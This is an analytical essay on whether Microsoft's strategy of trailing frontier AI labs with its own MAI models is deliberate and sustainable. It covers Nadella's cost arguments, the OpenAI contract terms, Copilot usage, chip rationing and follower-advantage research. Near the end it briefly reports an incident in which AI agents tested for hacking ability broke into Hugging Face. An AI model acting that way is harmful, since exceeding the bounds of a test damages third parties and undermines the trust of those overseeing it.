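A shopper who asks one seller can expect to pay $150. Asking two lowers the expected best price to $133, asking three lowers it to $125, and asking four lowers it to $120. The second inquiry therefore saves $17, the third $8 and the fourth $5. If each inquiry takes $6 worth of time, the shopper should stop after three, because a fourth would save less than the time is worth. Nadella applies the same reasoning to AI models, arguing that past some point the improvement from a better model is worth less than its extra cost.

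Improving a model's intelligence doesn't always bring diminishing returns. On a 50-step task where any mistake means failure, raising a model's reliability from 90 to 95 percent per step adds only 7 percentage points to its chance of finishing, while raising it from 95 to 99 percent adds 53. Returns rise steeply as the task comes within the model's reach, and they fall only once the model nearly always succeeds.

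Stigler's reasoning applies to tasks that models already do well, such as sorting email, but not to long jobs at the limit of their ability. Nadella's advice to spend intelligence "where outcomes vary and stakes are high" allows for this. Falling returns therefore follow from the claim that current models are already good enough, and are not a separate reason to buy a cheaper model.

#### Office work within reach

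Nadella writes that "the models are already plenty capable" for much everyday office work. Copilot's usage gives this some support. Parekh reports that the number of corporate users has more than doubled since January, and that AT&T, with about 18,000 seats, relies on Copilot for most of its personal productivity automation.

Copilot runs largely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so its popularity is evidence that frontier models are good enough for office work. It doesn't establish that models several months older would be. Microsoft began paying for Claude because OpenAI's models weren't good enough at Excel and PowerPoint, which suggests that older models might not be good enough either.

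If a job needs today's best model, a follower six months behind will be able to do it in six months. The delay is therefore temporary for any given job, but people may not keep giving Copilot the same jobs. Microsoft has already made agent mode, in which models reason for longer, the default in Office.

Nadella also expects the work to change. He argues that as intelligence gets cheaper, "work that was never worth doing starts to pay for itself". On balance this supports his case, because work that is worth doing only when AI is cheap is usually work where a failure does little harm, so a trailing model makes sense for it.

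#### Judging difficulty beforehand

Some tasks look easy until someone starts on them. For example, a fault in how two systems exchange data may seem, from the bug report, to need only a one-line fix.

Microsoft's published figures don't establish how often a router would misclassify tasks. Decision 1.1 averaged 78.8 percent accuracy on 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions, but these cover many kinds of decision, so the average is a poor measure of routing accuracy. If a router misclassified hard tasks at about the same rate, 21 percent of the time, the average cost in the example would be about $1.47, well above the cost of using the strong model for everything.

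Fusion's cascade is the best answer to this, because it doesn't need to know the difficulty in advance. In the example, the company would try the cheap model on every task and pass the failures to the strong one:

$0.05 + 0.2 × $1 = $0.25

That is one cent more than perfect routing, before the cost of the check. But the check has to recognize bad results. If it misses a tenth of the cheap model's failures, the average cost is $0.83, almost exactly the cost of using a router that predicts the right model beforehand with the same error rate.

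Checking a finished result is often easier than predicting one, especially for code with good automatic tests. Checking a market analysis or a letter to a client is harder because nobody can run it to see whether it works. Nadella's premise is therefore more believable for programming than for the office work he mostly writes about.

#### Swapping models

According to the essay, "the true economic test" is whether a company can swap models and get a better or cheaper outcome. Nadella had said something similar on a podcast in September. 许 reports that Nadella advised using every model while staying independent of each one. A company is locked in if its test results collapse when it replaces the underlying model.

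Lamanna has the same worry about Copilot, and said that building it around one supplier for too long would "bake in too much dependence on that model's behaviors". Microsoft has shown that swapping is possible with Decision 1.1, whose underlying model it changed from Alibaba's to Google's in under six weeks. But Decision 1.1 picks from fixed options, which makes it about the easiest kind of product to switch. An agent is harder because its instructions, tools and error handling are all developed around a particular model's behavior.

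Checking whether a swap was harmless is also slow. It takes thousands of test tasks to confirm a difference of two percentage points, and a company has to repeat the tests whenever a supplier updates its model. A large firm has the resources to do this, but a small one will probably trust whoever runs the router.

#### Who sells the router

Estrada points out that Microsoft sells the tools that make switching possible, which gives Nadella a commercial interest in the argument. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, calls the argument strong but convenient for the company that offers Copilot. Nadella's examples include the consumer-goods company Unilever and two things Microsoft sells, decision engines and Copilot Fusion.

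*Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable* makes the point more sharply about an earlier essay by Nadella. It accepts his warning that a few models could absorb most of the value in the economy, but calls this "a platform argument from the CEO of Microsoft". If the profits from AI went only to the frontier labs, Microsoft would depend on its own suppliers.

Nadella's argument can be right even though it serves Microsoft's interests, and Estrada thinks finance chiefs should be asking his question. But the advice leaves out that a company routing its work through Microsoft becomes more dependent on Microsoft, which has its own models to promote, even as it becomes less dependent on OpenAI or Anthropic. GitHub provides a safeguard by letting administrators see which models Fusion can pick from and switch any of them off. Companies still need their own tests,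 as Nadella himself recommends, to find out whether Fusion chose the best model for a given task.

His argument also applies to cheap models from any company. At normal prices, GPT-6 Luna costs less per task than MAI Code 2 Flash, though it scored about six points lower in Microsoft's tests. A customer who followed the essay's advice would try both, and might well send its easy work to OpenAI.

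## Whether Microsoft chose to follow

Nadella presents the lag as good economics. Microsoft can sell its customers other companies' best models while it trains cheaper ones of its own, so it doesn't need to be first. But three to six months behind may also be as close as Microsoft has managed to get, which would give it a reason to describe the lag as deliberate.

The lag would look the same whether or not Microsoft chose it, so the company's conduct is better evidence. A company that has chosen to trail must have been free to do otherwise. It should keep its training runs modest even when it could afford bigger ones, and it has no reason to promise to reach the frontier by a certain date. A company that is trying to catch up will hire researchers, enlarge its training runs quickly and set deadlines.

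### The contract with OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had invested $13.75 billion by April 2025, according to *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*, a CNBC report reprinted by NBC San Diego. In return, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in products such as Copilot. That right ran to 2030 under the terms Microsoft (2025) described in January of that year.

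The contract also limited what Microsoft could build for itself. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that Microsoft could not do its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most mental work, or train any model with more than a set amount of computing power. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives 2030 as the end of the ban on AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban, on developing AGI with OpenAI's research.

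The cap on computing power matters most because a low enough cap would have stopped Microsoft from training an ordinary language model as good as OpenAI's, which a ban on AGI would not have done. Goldman and Kahn give no figure for the cap, but Suleyman told them it was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale, which suggests that it did hold Microsoft back.

TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft then risked losing access to any later models. Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to develop its own replacements, but its contract with OpenAI restricted how good they could be.

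### A very tight second

Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 with several colleagues from Inflection, his AI startup. On 4 April 2025 he told CNBC that Microsoft gained from building models "three or six months behind". He called this "off-frontier" and said the strategy was "to really play a very tight second". He argued that waiting was cheaper and let Microsoft concentrate on particular uses, and that building the best model in the world first would duplicate very expensive work that OpenAI was already doing.

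Nadella gave the same range at DealBook nineteen months later, so he didn't make it up to excuse the models released at Ignite. This is the best evidence that Microsoft planned to follow. But the contract at least partly required what Suleyman was recommending. His arguments may have been sound, and Microsoft might have followed them without that requirement, but we can't tell from its decision because it wasn't free to choose otherwise.

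Microsoft's own models were also far from a tight second at the time, so "off-frontier" described what Suleyman wanted MAI to become. OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Copilot gained a similar feature within weeks, but MAI didn't release a reasoning model until MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026, almost 21 months after o1. By the usual definition the lag was much shorter, because MAI-Thinking-1 was far more capable than o1. While Microsoft and OpenAI were renegotiating their contract, The Decoder reported that Microsoft was struggling to replicate OpenAI's models.

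### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement. Microsoft (2025) announced that it could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The agreement still limits the computing power Microsoft can use, but only when it develops AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft described this limit as "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. The contract therefore does not explain why Microsoft has trailed the leading labs since then.

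Nine days later Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, with Karén Simonyan, who had come with him from Inflection, as chief scientist. Microsoft had already hired researchers for it from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman now said Microsoft must train frontier models "at the state-of-the-art level" with its own data and computing power, according to Dataconomy (2025). He also said he was looking for people with more fundamental research skills, as reported in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

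A company that planned to reuse other labs' methods would have less need for fundamental researchers. Microsoft also announced an attempt at the frontier within two weeks of getting permission, which it had little reason to do if it was content with second place.

The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) lists the changes, and Quartz (2026) adds that OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft stayed at 20 percent. The terms in late 2026, including the parts of the October agreement that the April announcement did not change, are as follows.

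| Subject | Terms | End date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and products | Microsoft has a licence, which is no longer exclusive | 2032 |
| OpenAI's confidential research methods | Microsoft has access | 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verifies AGI |
| Revenue share | OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent, up to a total cap; Microsoft pays OpenAI no share | 2030 |
| Ownership | Microsoft holds about 27 percent of OpenAI | none |
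| Cloud services | OpenAI's products normally come to Azure first, but OpenAI can sell them through any cloud | none announced |
| Microsoft's own AGI | Microsoft is free to pursue it, with a compute limit if it uses OpenAI's intellectual property | the limit ends once OpenAI declares AGI |

Three of these rows are less certain than the others. The April announcement doesn't mention research methods or the compute limit, so the October terms presumably still apply. The 27 percent stake also dates from October 2025. Parekh repeats the figure a year later, but Amazon said in February that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI (Directions on Microsoft, 2026), and new shares normally dilute existing owners.

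These terms make following attractive for now. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032, and it profits when OpenAI does well. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. That was about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, and more than it made from either Xbox or search and advertising. Racing OpenAI at full speed would mean spending heavily to beat a company that Microsoft partly owns.

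They also give Microsoft a deadline. It could lose access to OpenAI's research methods by 2030 and to its models after 2032, so it can't leave frontier development to OpenAI indefinitely. When Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, suggested to Nadella in June 2026 that Microsoft's time was limited, Nadella agreed and said, "there's five years of it".

### Learning from OpenAI's models

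In that interview, Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella also said Microsoft gets some of its performance gains by distilling from OpenAI's technology at the very end of training and then adding more reinforcement learning. The same week, Suleyman told Semafor that he refuses to let Microsoft distill existing models.

The two men may have been talking about different models. Nadella said that Microsoft has "effectively two frontiers", its own and OpenAI's. (The two frontiers in his December essay, as Constantin summarises it, are a different pair.) The technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 rules out distillation from other companies' models at every stage, so Nadella was probably describing a separate line of models based on OpenAI's work. That line would give Microsoft a cheap and legal way to stay close behind OpenAI.

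Microsoft's decision to train the MAI models without distilling from OpenAI's makes more sense for a company that wants models it can keep after 2032 and eventually lead with than for one that only wants to be three to six months behind at the lowest cost. Distillation would be the obvious way to do the latter. Training without it also suits Microsoft's plan to license MAI models to businesses that want to train them further on their own data, which Nadella said they can't do as deeply with OpenAI's models.

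OpenAI's models can help MAI even without distillation. In the spring of 2026 Suleyman told the journalist Reed Albergotti that there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier", because Microsoft can use preview versions of the best models in its own development work. In *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, Albergotti (2026) saw "a generous serving of cope" in this, since Suleyman surely wants to lead, but thought that staying close behind might be a smart strategy when chips and energy are scarce.

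### Paying Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. According to Parekh, Lamanna proposed paying Anthropic for better models. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna says, because Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, objected to the price. Lamanna won Nadella over with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better at Excel calculations and made better-looking slides. Microsoft added the models to Office that September.

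This was five months after Suleyman told CNBC about staying a tight second and concentrating on specific uses. Few of Microsoft's uses for AI are as specific or as important as Excel. Yet in Parekh's account, Microsoft was choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic, and no MAI model was in contention. If Microsoft had had a model three to six months behind the leaders, it could have offered that model for Excel, or at least used it to bargain.

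Anthropic's role in Copilot then grew. Microsoft worked with Anthropic on Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work that resembles Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and included the agent in a $99 subscription. Nadella told Thompson in June that his own Cowork already used OpenAI's models by default and that customers would be able to choose which models to use. Thompson noted afterwards that Microsoft's documentation still described Cowork as using Anthropic's models.

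Nadella also gave Anthropic much of the credit for the change that ended GitHub Copilot's early lead. GitHub Copilot at first completed lines of code as a programmer typed. Then, he said, "Anthropic showed up with a model" and a different approach, in which an agent works through the whole task. Thompson asked whether Microsoft had been "lulled to sleep" by relying so much on OpenAI. Nadella answered that there was now far more competition and that he was glad Microsoft had made the bet. He didn't say that Microsoft had meant to leave model-building to others.

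### MAI-Thinking-1 and the summer of 2026

At its Build conference on 2 June 2026, Microsoft released seven MAI models, including MAI-Thinking-1. Tech Times reports that people preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons run by Surge, a company that collects human ratings. Microsoft commissioned the comparisons, and the results of such tests depend heavily on which questions the raters see.

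MAI-Thinking-1 was claimed to match the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on coding benchmarks. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, confuses this with the blind-test result and says the model matched Opus in blind tests, which makes it look better than it was.

"We got here in six months," Suleyman told Semafor, saying that Microsoft had now matched the state of the art of a few months earlier. That would put the start at about December 2025, just after the contract changed. But in November 2025 Suleyman had told Goldman and Kahn that his division had already been working towards self-sufficiency for about a year. Counting from that earlier start, MAI took roughly a year and a half, and the old cap was in force for most of the first year.

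Either figure suggests that Microsoft lagged in June because it started late. Suleyman told Semafor that the company had the resources "to make sure that we do catch up", and he objected to critics who thought the leading labs were too far ahead. He didn't describe the lag as one that Microsoft meant to keep.

He also said Microsoft could be the cheapest company at the frontier, and over the summer it began to save money with its own models. It told employees in some divisions that they would lose access to Anthropic's Claude Code and should use GitHub Copilot instead. Semafor's sources attributed the change to the high cost of tokens and Microsoft's wish to improve its own product by using it, though some of the employees saw cost as the only reason.

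On 7 July Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with MAI models in some applications to reduce costs. According to Wheatley's account of the report, the change affected "tens of thousands of prompts" in programs such as Excel and Outlook. Copilot handles many millions of prompts a week, and even if Microsoft had moved 90,000 a week out of only 5 million, that would be less than 2 percent.

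A company would do this if it thought a weaker model was good enough for some tasks. Later that month Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors that using a wider range of models was "a margin improvement opportunity", according to Ehsan. But the small number of prompts means that Microsoft either had found few tasks it trusted MAI with or was being very careful. In October it was still on course to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year.

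### Who gets the chips

Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft divides its computing power among its cloud business, Azure; its own applications, such as Copilot; and research, including the MAI models. Microsoft doesn't have enough chips for all three, so it refuses to rent raw computing power to "neolabs" (new AI companies), although he said renting it out would be an easy way to raise Azure's revenue.

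Hood had told investors in January that Microsoft supplies chips first to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research and development, and gives Azure the remainder, according to The Next Web's *Nadella won't call it a bubble* (2026). Azure had grown by 39 percent, and Hood said that growth would have passed 40 percent if those chips had gone to Azure instead. A Michigan pension fund sued Microsoft in June, alleging that it had hidden this diversion of chips before its market value fell by $357 billion in January.

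By July the shortage was worse. An executive told Business Insider that no capacity was left after Microsoft had supplied internal businesses "like M365 and Microsoft AI" and the frontier labs that rent from it. Microsoft was looking to rent capacity from Amazon and Google.

MAI is therefore behind Copilot in the queue but ahead of many paying customers. Microsoft would be unlikely to let its cloud growth suffer for a research program it considered optional, but it also hasn't given MAI everything it could. How a company rations depends on both its priorities and its limits, so the shortage is about equally consistent with Microsoft choosing to lag and being unable to avoid it.

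The shortage may have resulted partly from an earlier choice. Thompson reminded Nadella of reports from early 2025 that Microsoft was pausing some data-center projects. Nadella said he hadn't wanted to build for a single customer, and that a cloud company needs data centers spread around the world instead of 10 gigawatts in Texas. He denied having invested too little. But some of the chips MAI lacked in 2026 could have gone into data centers that Microsoft decided against in 2025, when it still expected OpenAI to supply its best models for years.

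The price of a training run doesn't explain the lag. Pretraining MAI-Base-2 took 16,000 chips 38 days:

16,000 × 38 × 24 ≈ 14.6 million chip-hours

If such a chip rents for $5 an hour, which is a guess, the run cost about $73 million, less than 4 percent of what Microsoft pays Anthropic in a year. If OpenAI used four times the computing power for its comparable model, as Suleyman told staff, matching it would have cost Microsoft about $220 million more. Ehsan puts Microsoft's capital spending in the year to June 2026 at $115.95 billion.

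For a company that spends as much as Microsoft, the difference in price between a leading model's final training run and a following model's is small, although Suleyman argued in 2025 that frontier models were too expensive to duplicate. Experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning could multiply the cost several times, and a chip is worth more than its rent when Microsoft has none to spare. Still, MAI is more likely to lack chips at the right moment, experienced researchers and methods that other labs keep secret than money.

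### Promises to reach the frontier

Microsoft's public statements have moved back and forth since Suleyman first described the strategy.

| Date | Speaker | What he said about Microsoft's models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Suleyman | They should be three to six months behind |
| November 2025 | Suleyman | They must be state of the art, though it will take several years |
| April 2026 | Suleyman | They should reach the state of the art by 2027 |
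| April 2026 | Suleyman | Being just behind is an enormous advantage |
| June 2026 | Suleyman | Microsoft will catch up |
| June 2026 | Nadella | They are already competitive at the frontier |
| November 2026 | Nadella | A lag of three to six months is acceptable |

"We must deliver the absolute frontier," Suleyman says in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026), published on 2 April. Albergotti's article about the advantage of being just behind appeared the next day and was based on a conversation earlier that week. Suleyman may have meant that following was useful until Microsoft could lead. He may also have told each journalist only the more flattering part of the story.

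Microsoft's target of building advanced AI models by 2027 is hard to reconcile with a choice to stay behind. eWeek's *Microsoft Plans to Build Advanced AI Models by 2027* describes a 12-to-18-month plan, which would end between April and October 2027. Microsoft also made Suleyman head of frontier models and strategy. According to Technology Magazine's *Mustafa Suleyman*, the job involves building frontier models with the help of a long-term "frontier scale compute roadmap".

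MAI's training runs have grown to match. MAI-Base-2 used twice as many chips as the base model of MAI-Thinking-1, and it has 80 billion active parameters instead of 35 billion. By the rough estimates available, pretraining took about seven times as many operations, and the two releases that bracket this growth were less than half a year apart. A company that wanted to stay at a fixed distance would enlarge its runs only about as fast as the leaders do, which by Microsoft's own long-run figure is 6.3-fold in a whole year. (MAI-Thinking-1 was only a medium-sized model, so part of the increase is a change in the kind of model Microsoft was training.)

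Some of Suleyman's other remarks suggest a more relaxed plan. *Microsoft AI chief says company was "set free" from OpenAI* (2026) reports that he sees no urgent need "to fill a gap in three months' time or six months' time", because Microsoft has OpenAI, Anthropic and thousands of other models, but that the company must be able to produce state-of-the-art models at frontier scale within five years. Counting from June 2026, that deadline falls in 2031, shortly before Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs out. On this timetable, Microsoft can follow other labs for a while but must be able to lead by then.

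Nadella gave Thompson the most principled argument for not trying to lead everywhere. He said that Microsoft does badly when it acts "out of envy", and agreed that its Zune music player was an example. He said it does best as a platform on which other companies build. But when asked in the same conversation whether MAI models would become fully competitive with other general frontier models, he replied, "They are", which, if true, would mean that Microsoft has no lag to justify.

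The cheap models at Ignite don't show whether Microsoft chose to follow, because the leading labs sell cheap models too, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Comparing each company's best models is more useful. Microsoft had nothing to release in November that rivaled OpenAI's or Anthropic's best, since MAI-Base-2 was still in post-training when Microsoft announced it in October.

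Microsoft's general models probably trail because MAI started late, under a contract that restricted it, and has not yet caught up. Microsoft did choose how hard to try. It supplied Copilot with chips before MAI, and it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without the shortcut of distillation. It could do both because it had OpenAI's models to use in the meantime. Nadella's remark at DealBook fits this explanation better if he called the lag acceptable than if he called it deliberate, as Monitor's paraphrase has it.

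The 2027 target may provide a clearer test. If MAI reaches the frontier and Microsoft then holds back its training runs to save money, it will have chosen to follow. Missing the target would be weaker evidence of a choice, because Microsoft could miss it through lack of ability or lack of interest, and it would have a strong incentive to say it lacked interest.

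## Whether a follower's position can be held

Microsoft may not have fully chosen to trail the leading labs, but trailing could still be a good position. Business research suggests that followers tend to win when a product is easy to imitate and they control how it reaches customers. Microsoft has more of that control than almost any other company, at least in offices. It is less clear that AI models are easy to imitate, or that either condition will last.

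### When followers win

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, describe three ways a pioneer can protect its lead. It can stay ahead technically through patents or experience, it can secure scarce resources before anyone else wants them, or its customers may find it expensive to switch. A follower, however, can copy research it didn't pay for and wait to see which technology customers want. It may also face a pioneer that has become slow to change.

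Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) examines who profits from an invention. Selling an invention takes what Teece calls complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force and a repair service. The inventor has time to build or rent these assets if the invention is hard to copy, but if it is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to whoever already owns them. Teece's best-known example is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI brought to market in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and maintenance that EMI was poorly equipped to provide, while General Electric already had a medical sales and service network. EMI left the business within about eight years.

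In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) studied pioneers in 50 product categories. Earlier researchers had mostly surveyed surviving companies, which left out the pioneers that had failed. Golder and Tellis instead used reports from the time, and found that 47 percent of pioneers failed and that their average market share was 10 percent. The companies that led early in a market's growth had a failure rate of 8 percent and an average share of 28 percent, although they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

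This research supports entering late more than staying behind. The successful followers arrived after the pioneer and then caught up with or overtook it. Nadella accepts trailing in each new generation of models. That is more like selling a store brand, which can be very profitable, but mainly for the company that owns the store.

### Teams and Windows Phone

Slack launched its workplace chat program in 2014. Microsoft followed with Teams in March 2017 and included it in Office 365 subscriptions at no extra charge. By July 2019 Teams had 13 million daily users, more than the 10 million Slack had last reported. Slack complained to the European Commission about the bundling in 2020 and agreed that December to sell itself to Salesforce for $27.7 billion. Both of the followers' conditions held, since chat software is easy to imitate and Microsoft already had contracts with most of the companies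 that might have bought Slack.

Windows Phone entered its market about as late as Teams did, but it failed. Microsoft launched it in late 2010, more than three years after Apple's iPhone and two years after the first Android phone. Many reviewers liked it. But developers wrote apps for the iPhone and Android because those phones had more users, and the apps attracted still more. Google also let manufacturers use Android for free, while Microsoft charged them. Microsoft's strong position in office computers helped little because people bought phones from mobile networks. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion the next year.

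AI models are currently more like chat software than phones, because a developer can often replace one model with another in the same application, and a model doesn't need its own app store. Switching could become harder if agents accumulate memories, tools and permissions that work with only one company's models. Nadella is trying to prevent this. He told investors in July that a company should keep its harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) separate from the model, so that any model is "swappable" (Microsoft, 2026).

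The comparison with Teams makes Microsoft's position look stronger than it is. Teams cost Office customers nothing extra, while Microsoft charges for Copilot. Teams also competed with Slack, a small company with one main product, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly to businesses and can also reach them through other cloud providers.

### Azure and Copilot

The best evidence that customers will buy AI from Microsoft, whoever made the model, is Azure's revenue. It reached $33.17 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September, 48 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Microsoft released the figure in October, the first time it had given Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars.

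Some of that money comes from the labs Microsoft is following. In July, Microsoft said that nearly 90 percent of the past year's cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier labs. But Bishop reports that OpenAI alone brought Microsoft $10 billion in the following quarter. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results list total cloud revenue of $63.9 billion for that quarter, so OpenAI's share was about 16 percent if all $10 billion counts as cloud revenue. 卜 reports that Nadella expects frontier labs to build their own infrastructure eventually, so Microsoft can't count on keeping that revenue. According to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Nadella said in October that relying on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" was not a business.

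Microsoft last reported a count of paid Copilot seats in July, when it had more than 30 million. In October Nadella said only that daily users had risen by nearly 50 percent in a quarter. Microsoft can put a Copilot button in front of everyone in the Microsoft 365 installed base, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* notes that 30 million seats is less than 7 percent of that base, which must therefore exceed about 430 million.

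Microsoft's control over which model people use is stronger. Millward reports that 90 percent of Copilot queries now use auto mode, in which Microsoft's software picks the model. A rival with a better model can't easily win those queries by advertising to the people who type them. When an MAI model becomes good enough for a task, Microsoft can move that task to it without persuading users to switch.

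### The value of customers' own data

Nadella thinks general models will become a replaceable input, and that lasting value will come from what each company knows about its own work. According to 许, he told his Stanford class that a company that only uses general models may be unable to keep its value, and should instead build a "hill-climbing machine". To do this, the company writes private tests of the results it wants, collects records of how its employees do the work, and trains models on both until they score higher. Microsoft plans to offer this as a service in Microsoft 365, which could, for example, observe how a human-resources team brings in new employees and draft tests from that.

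In July Microsoft also set up Frontier Co., a group of 6,000 engineers and industry experts who work inside customers' businesses. Microsoft had already tried this approach in 330 projects for 164 customers.

The clearest example in Nadella's December essay is a system that Unilever and Microsoft built to process trade claims. Its customized open-weight model matched frontier models on the same tests at far lower cost, according to 凤凰网's *纳德拉：AI竞争的下半场，赢家不是用AI最多的企业* (2026). This supports Nadella's claim that good tests and relevant data can make up for a weaker model. But the model was open-weight, so there is reason to doubt that Microsoft needs to train its own.

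A company's data and evaluations keep their value when a better model comes out, but a model it has customized may not, because the next general model could outperform it without customization. Nadella's argument is therefore stronger for data and evaluations than for customized models, which are part of what Microsoft wants to sell.

It is also unclear who profits, because the data, a complementary asset in Teece's terms, belongs to Microsoft's customers. Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked in July how Microsoft would benefit from a shift to open and custom models when it was so exposed to the frontier labs. Nadella talked about customers controlling their own destiny. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, answered more directly that Azure earns money whichever model a customer runs.

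Her answer works as long as customers run their models on Azure. If they really own their data, tests and harness, they can take them to another cloud. To keep them, Microsoft would then have to rely on the considerable inconvenience of moving years of email, documents and permissions.

### Competition from open-weight models

The best open-weight models trail the leaders by about as long as Microsoft's own models do, and anyone can run them without paying for their training. 林易 (2026), in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, reports that in September the host of the All-In podcast roughly estimated the price of a million output tokens at $50 from OpenAI and 15 to 60 cents from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. Even the higher DeepSeek price is about an eighth of what Microsoft will normally charge for output from MAI Code 2, though a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower cost per task.

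Nadella welcomed this competition. He compared closed models to Windows and Microsoft's SQL Server database, and open models to Linux and MySQL, which kept the prices of the Microsoft products in check. He said the companies that build applications couldn't survive if model makers took all the profit. The history partly supports him, since Microsoft now makes a lot of money renting out servers that run Linux. But MAI makes models, so it is in the position of the people who sold Windows servers in competition with Linux.

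Nadella gave a similar answer when an interviewer suggested that most firms want to manage their inventory, not prove Fermat's theorem, and might choose cheap Chinese models such as Kimi. According to The Next Web, he argued that a model's origin matters less than the infrastructure around it. Azure's catalog has more than 11,000 models.

MAI's models have a narrower appeal, to companies that won't use a Chinese model or want to know what data went into a model before they build on it. Microsoft also says that MAI-Base-2 took 4 to 12 times less computing power to pretrain than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base would have needed for the same quality, according to Ehsan, who calls the DeepSeek model the best open base model. If so, Microsoft can compete with open-weight developers on training efficiency, though customers who download a free model don't care what it cost to train.

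Open-weight models therefore threaten MAI much more than they threaten Microsoft. Microsoft could build on them, as it already did for Decision 1.1, if its own training fell behind. This fallback depends on other companies continuing to give models away.

### Cheaper models from the leading labs

A leading lab can undercut a follower by using its best model to train a smaller one. The lab has already paid for the large model, doesn't need anyone's permission to distill it, and can start before releasing it. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, nearly matched GPT-6 Astra within weeks at a much lower cost. A follower that is five months behind and doesn't use distillation will struggle to do the same.

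Microsoft's price advantage over OpenAI is also small. At its normal price, MAI Code 2 costs 81 percent as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI could match it by cutting Sol's price by 19 percent. Cuts of that size are ordinary in this business, and Anthropic made one with Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI would have to cut Sol's price by 59 percent to match Microsoft's half-price promotion, but Microsoft can't make that discount permanent without losing the income.

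Microsoft's position is stronger inside its own products, where it saves money whenever a cheaper model can do the job and doesn't have to beat rivals on price. Nadella told investors that an MAI voice model had cut chip costs by 89 percent in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, and that an image model had cut them by up to 84 percent in PowerPoint. He didn't say which models they replaced. If Microsoft had been using large models for small jobs, a small model from OpenAI might have saved nearly as much.

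OpenAI's cheap models also help Microsoft, which can run them without paying a fee. Price cuts hurt Microsoft mainly where it sells MAI models to outside developers, who can compare prices. They also make it harder to justify training MAI models. The remaining reasons to train them are that they could reduce what Microsoft pays Anthropic and could replace OpenAI's models after Microsoft's licence ends.

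### Models the leaders withhold

Copilot's customers aren't affected by the lag in Microsoft's own models as long as other labs supply Microsoft with their newest ones. If those labs stopped, customers would immediately be as far behind as the best model Microsoft still had.

OpenAI can't easily withhold new models from Microsoft before Microsoft's licence ends, because the licence covers even models OpenAI makes after reaching AGI, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, a report on the October 2025 agreement. Anthropic has more freedom, and more reason to use it, because its Claude Cowork competes with Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Anthropic could raise its prices or keep new models for its own products for a few months. It would lose some of the about $2 billion that Microsoft pays it each year, but it might accept that loss if Copilot were taking its customers.

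A lab might also withhold a model from everyone because it isn't safe to release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. This would do Microsoft less harm, and might even help it, because its rivals' products wouldn't have the model either. The danger is that the lab could still use the model itself in the meantime, especially for research.

Nadella responds to both kinds of withholding by avoiding reliance on any single model. "You can't be subject to the refusals of one model," he told investors in July. He was discussing an incident in which AI agents being tested on their hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He said that repairing the damage done by one model may require another, and that a company that defends itself with AI can't stop just because "a given model goes away".

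His own example also shows the limit of this plan. In Microsoft's security system, the small MAI model handles 90 percent of the tasks and a frontier model handles the rest. If every frontier model disappeared, Microsoft would lose help with the tasks that are hardest for its own model, which in security may be the ones that matter most. Having several frontier suppliers protects Microsoft if it loses one, but MAI can't yet replace them all.

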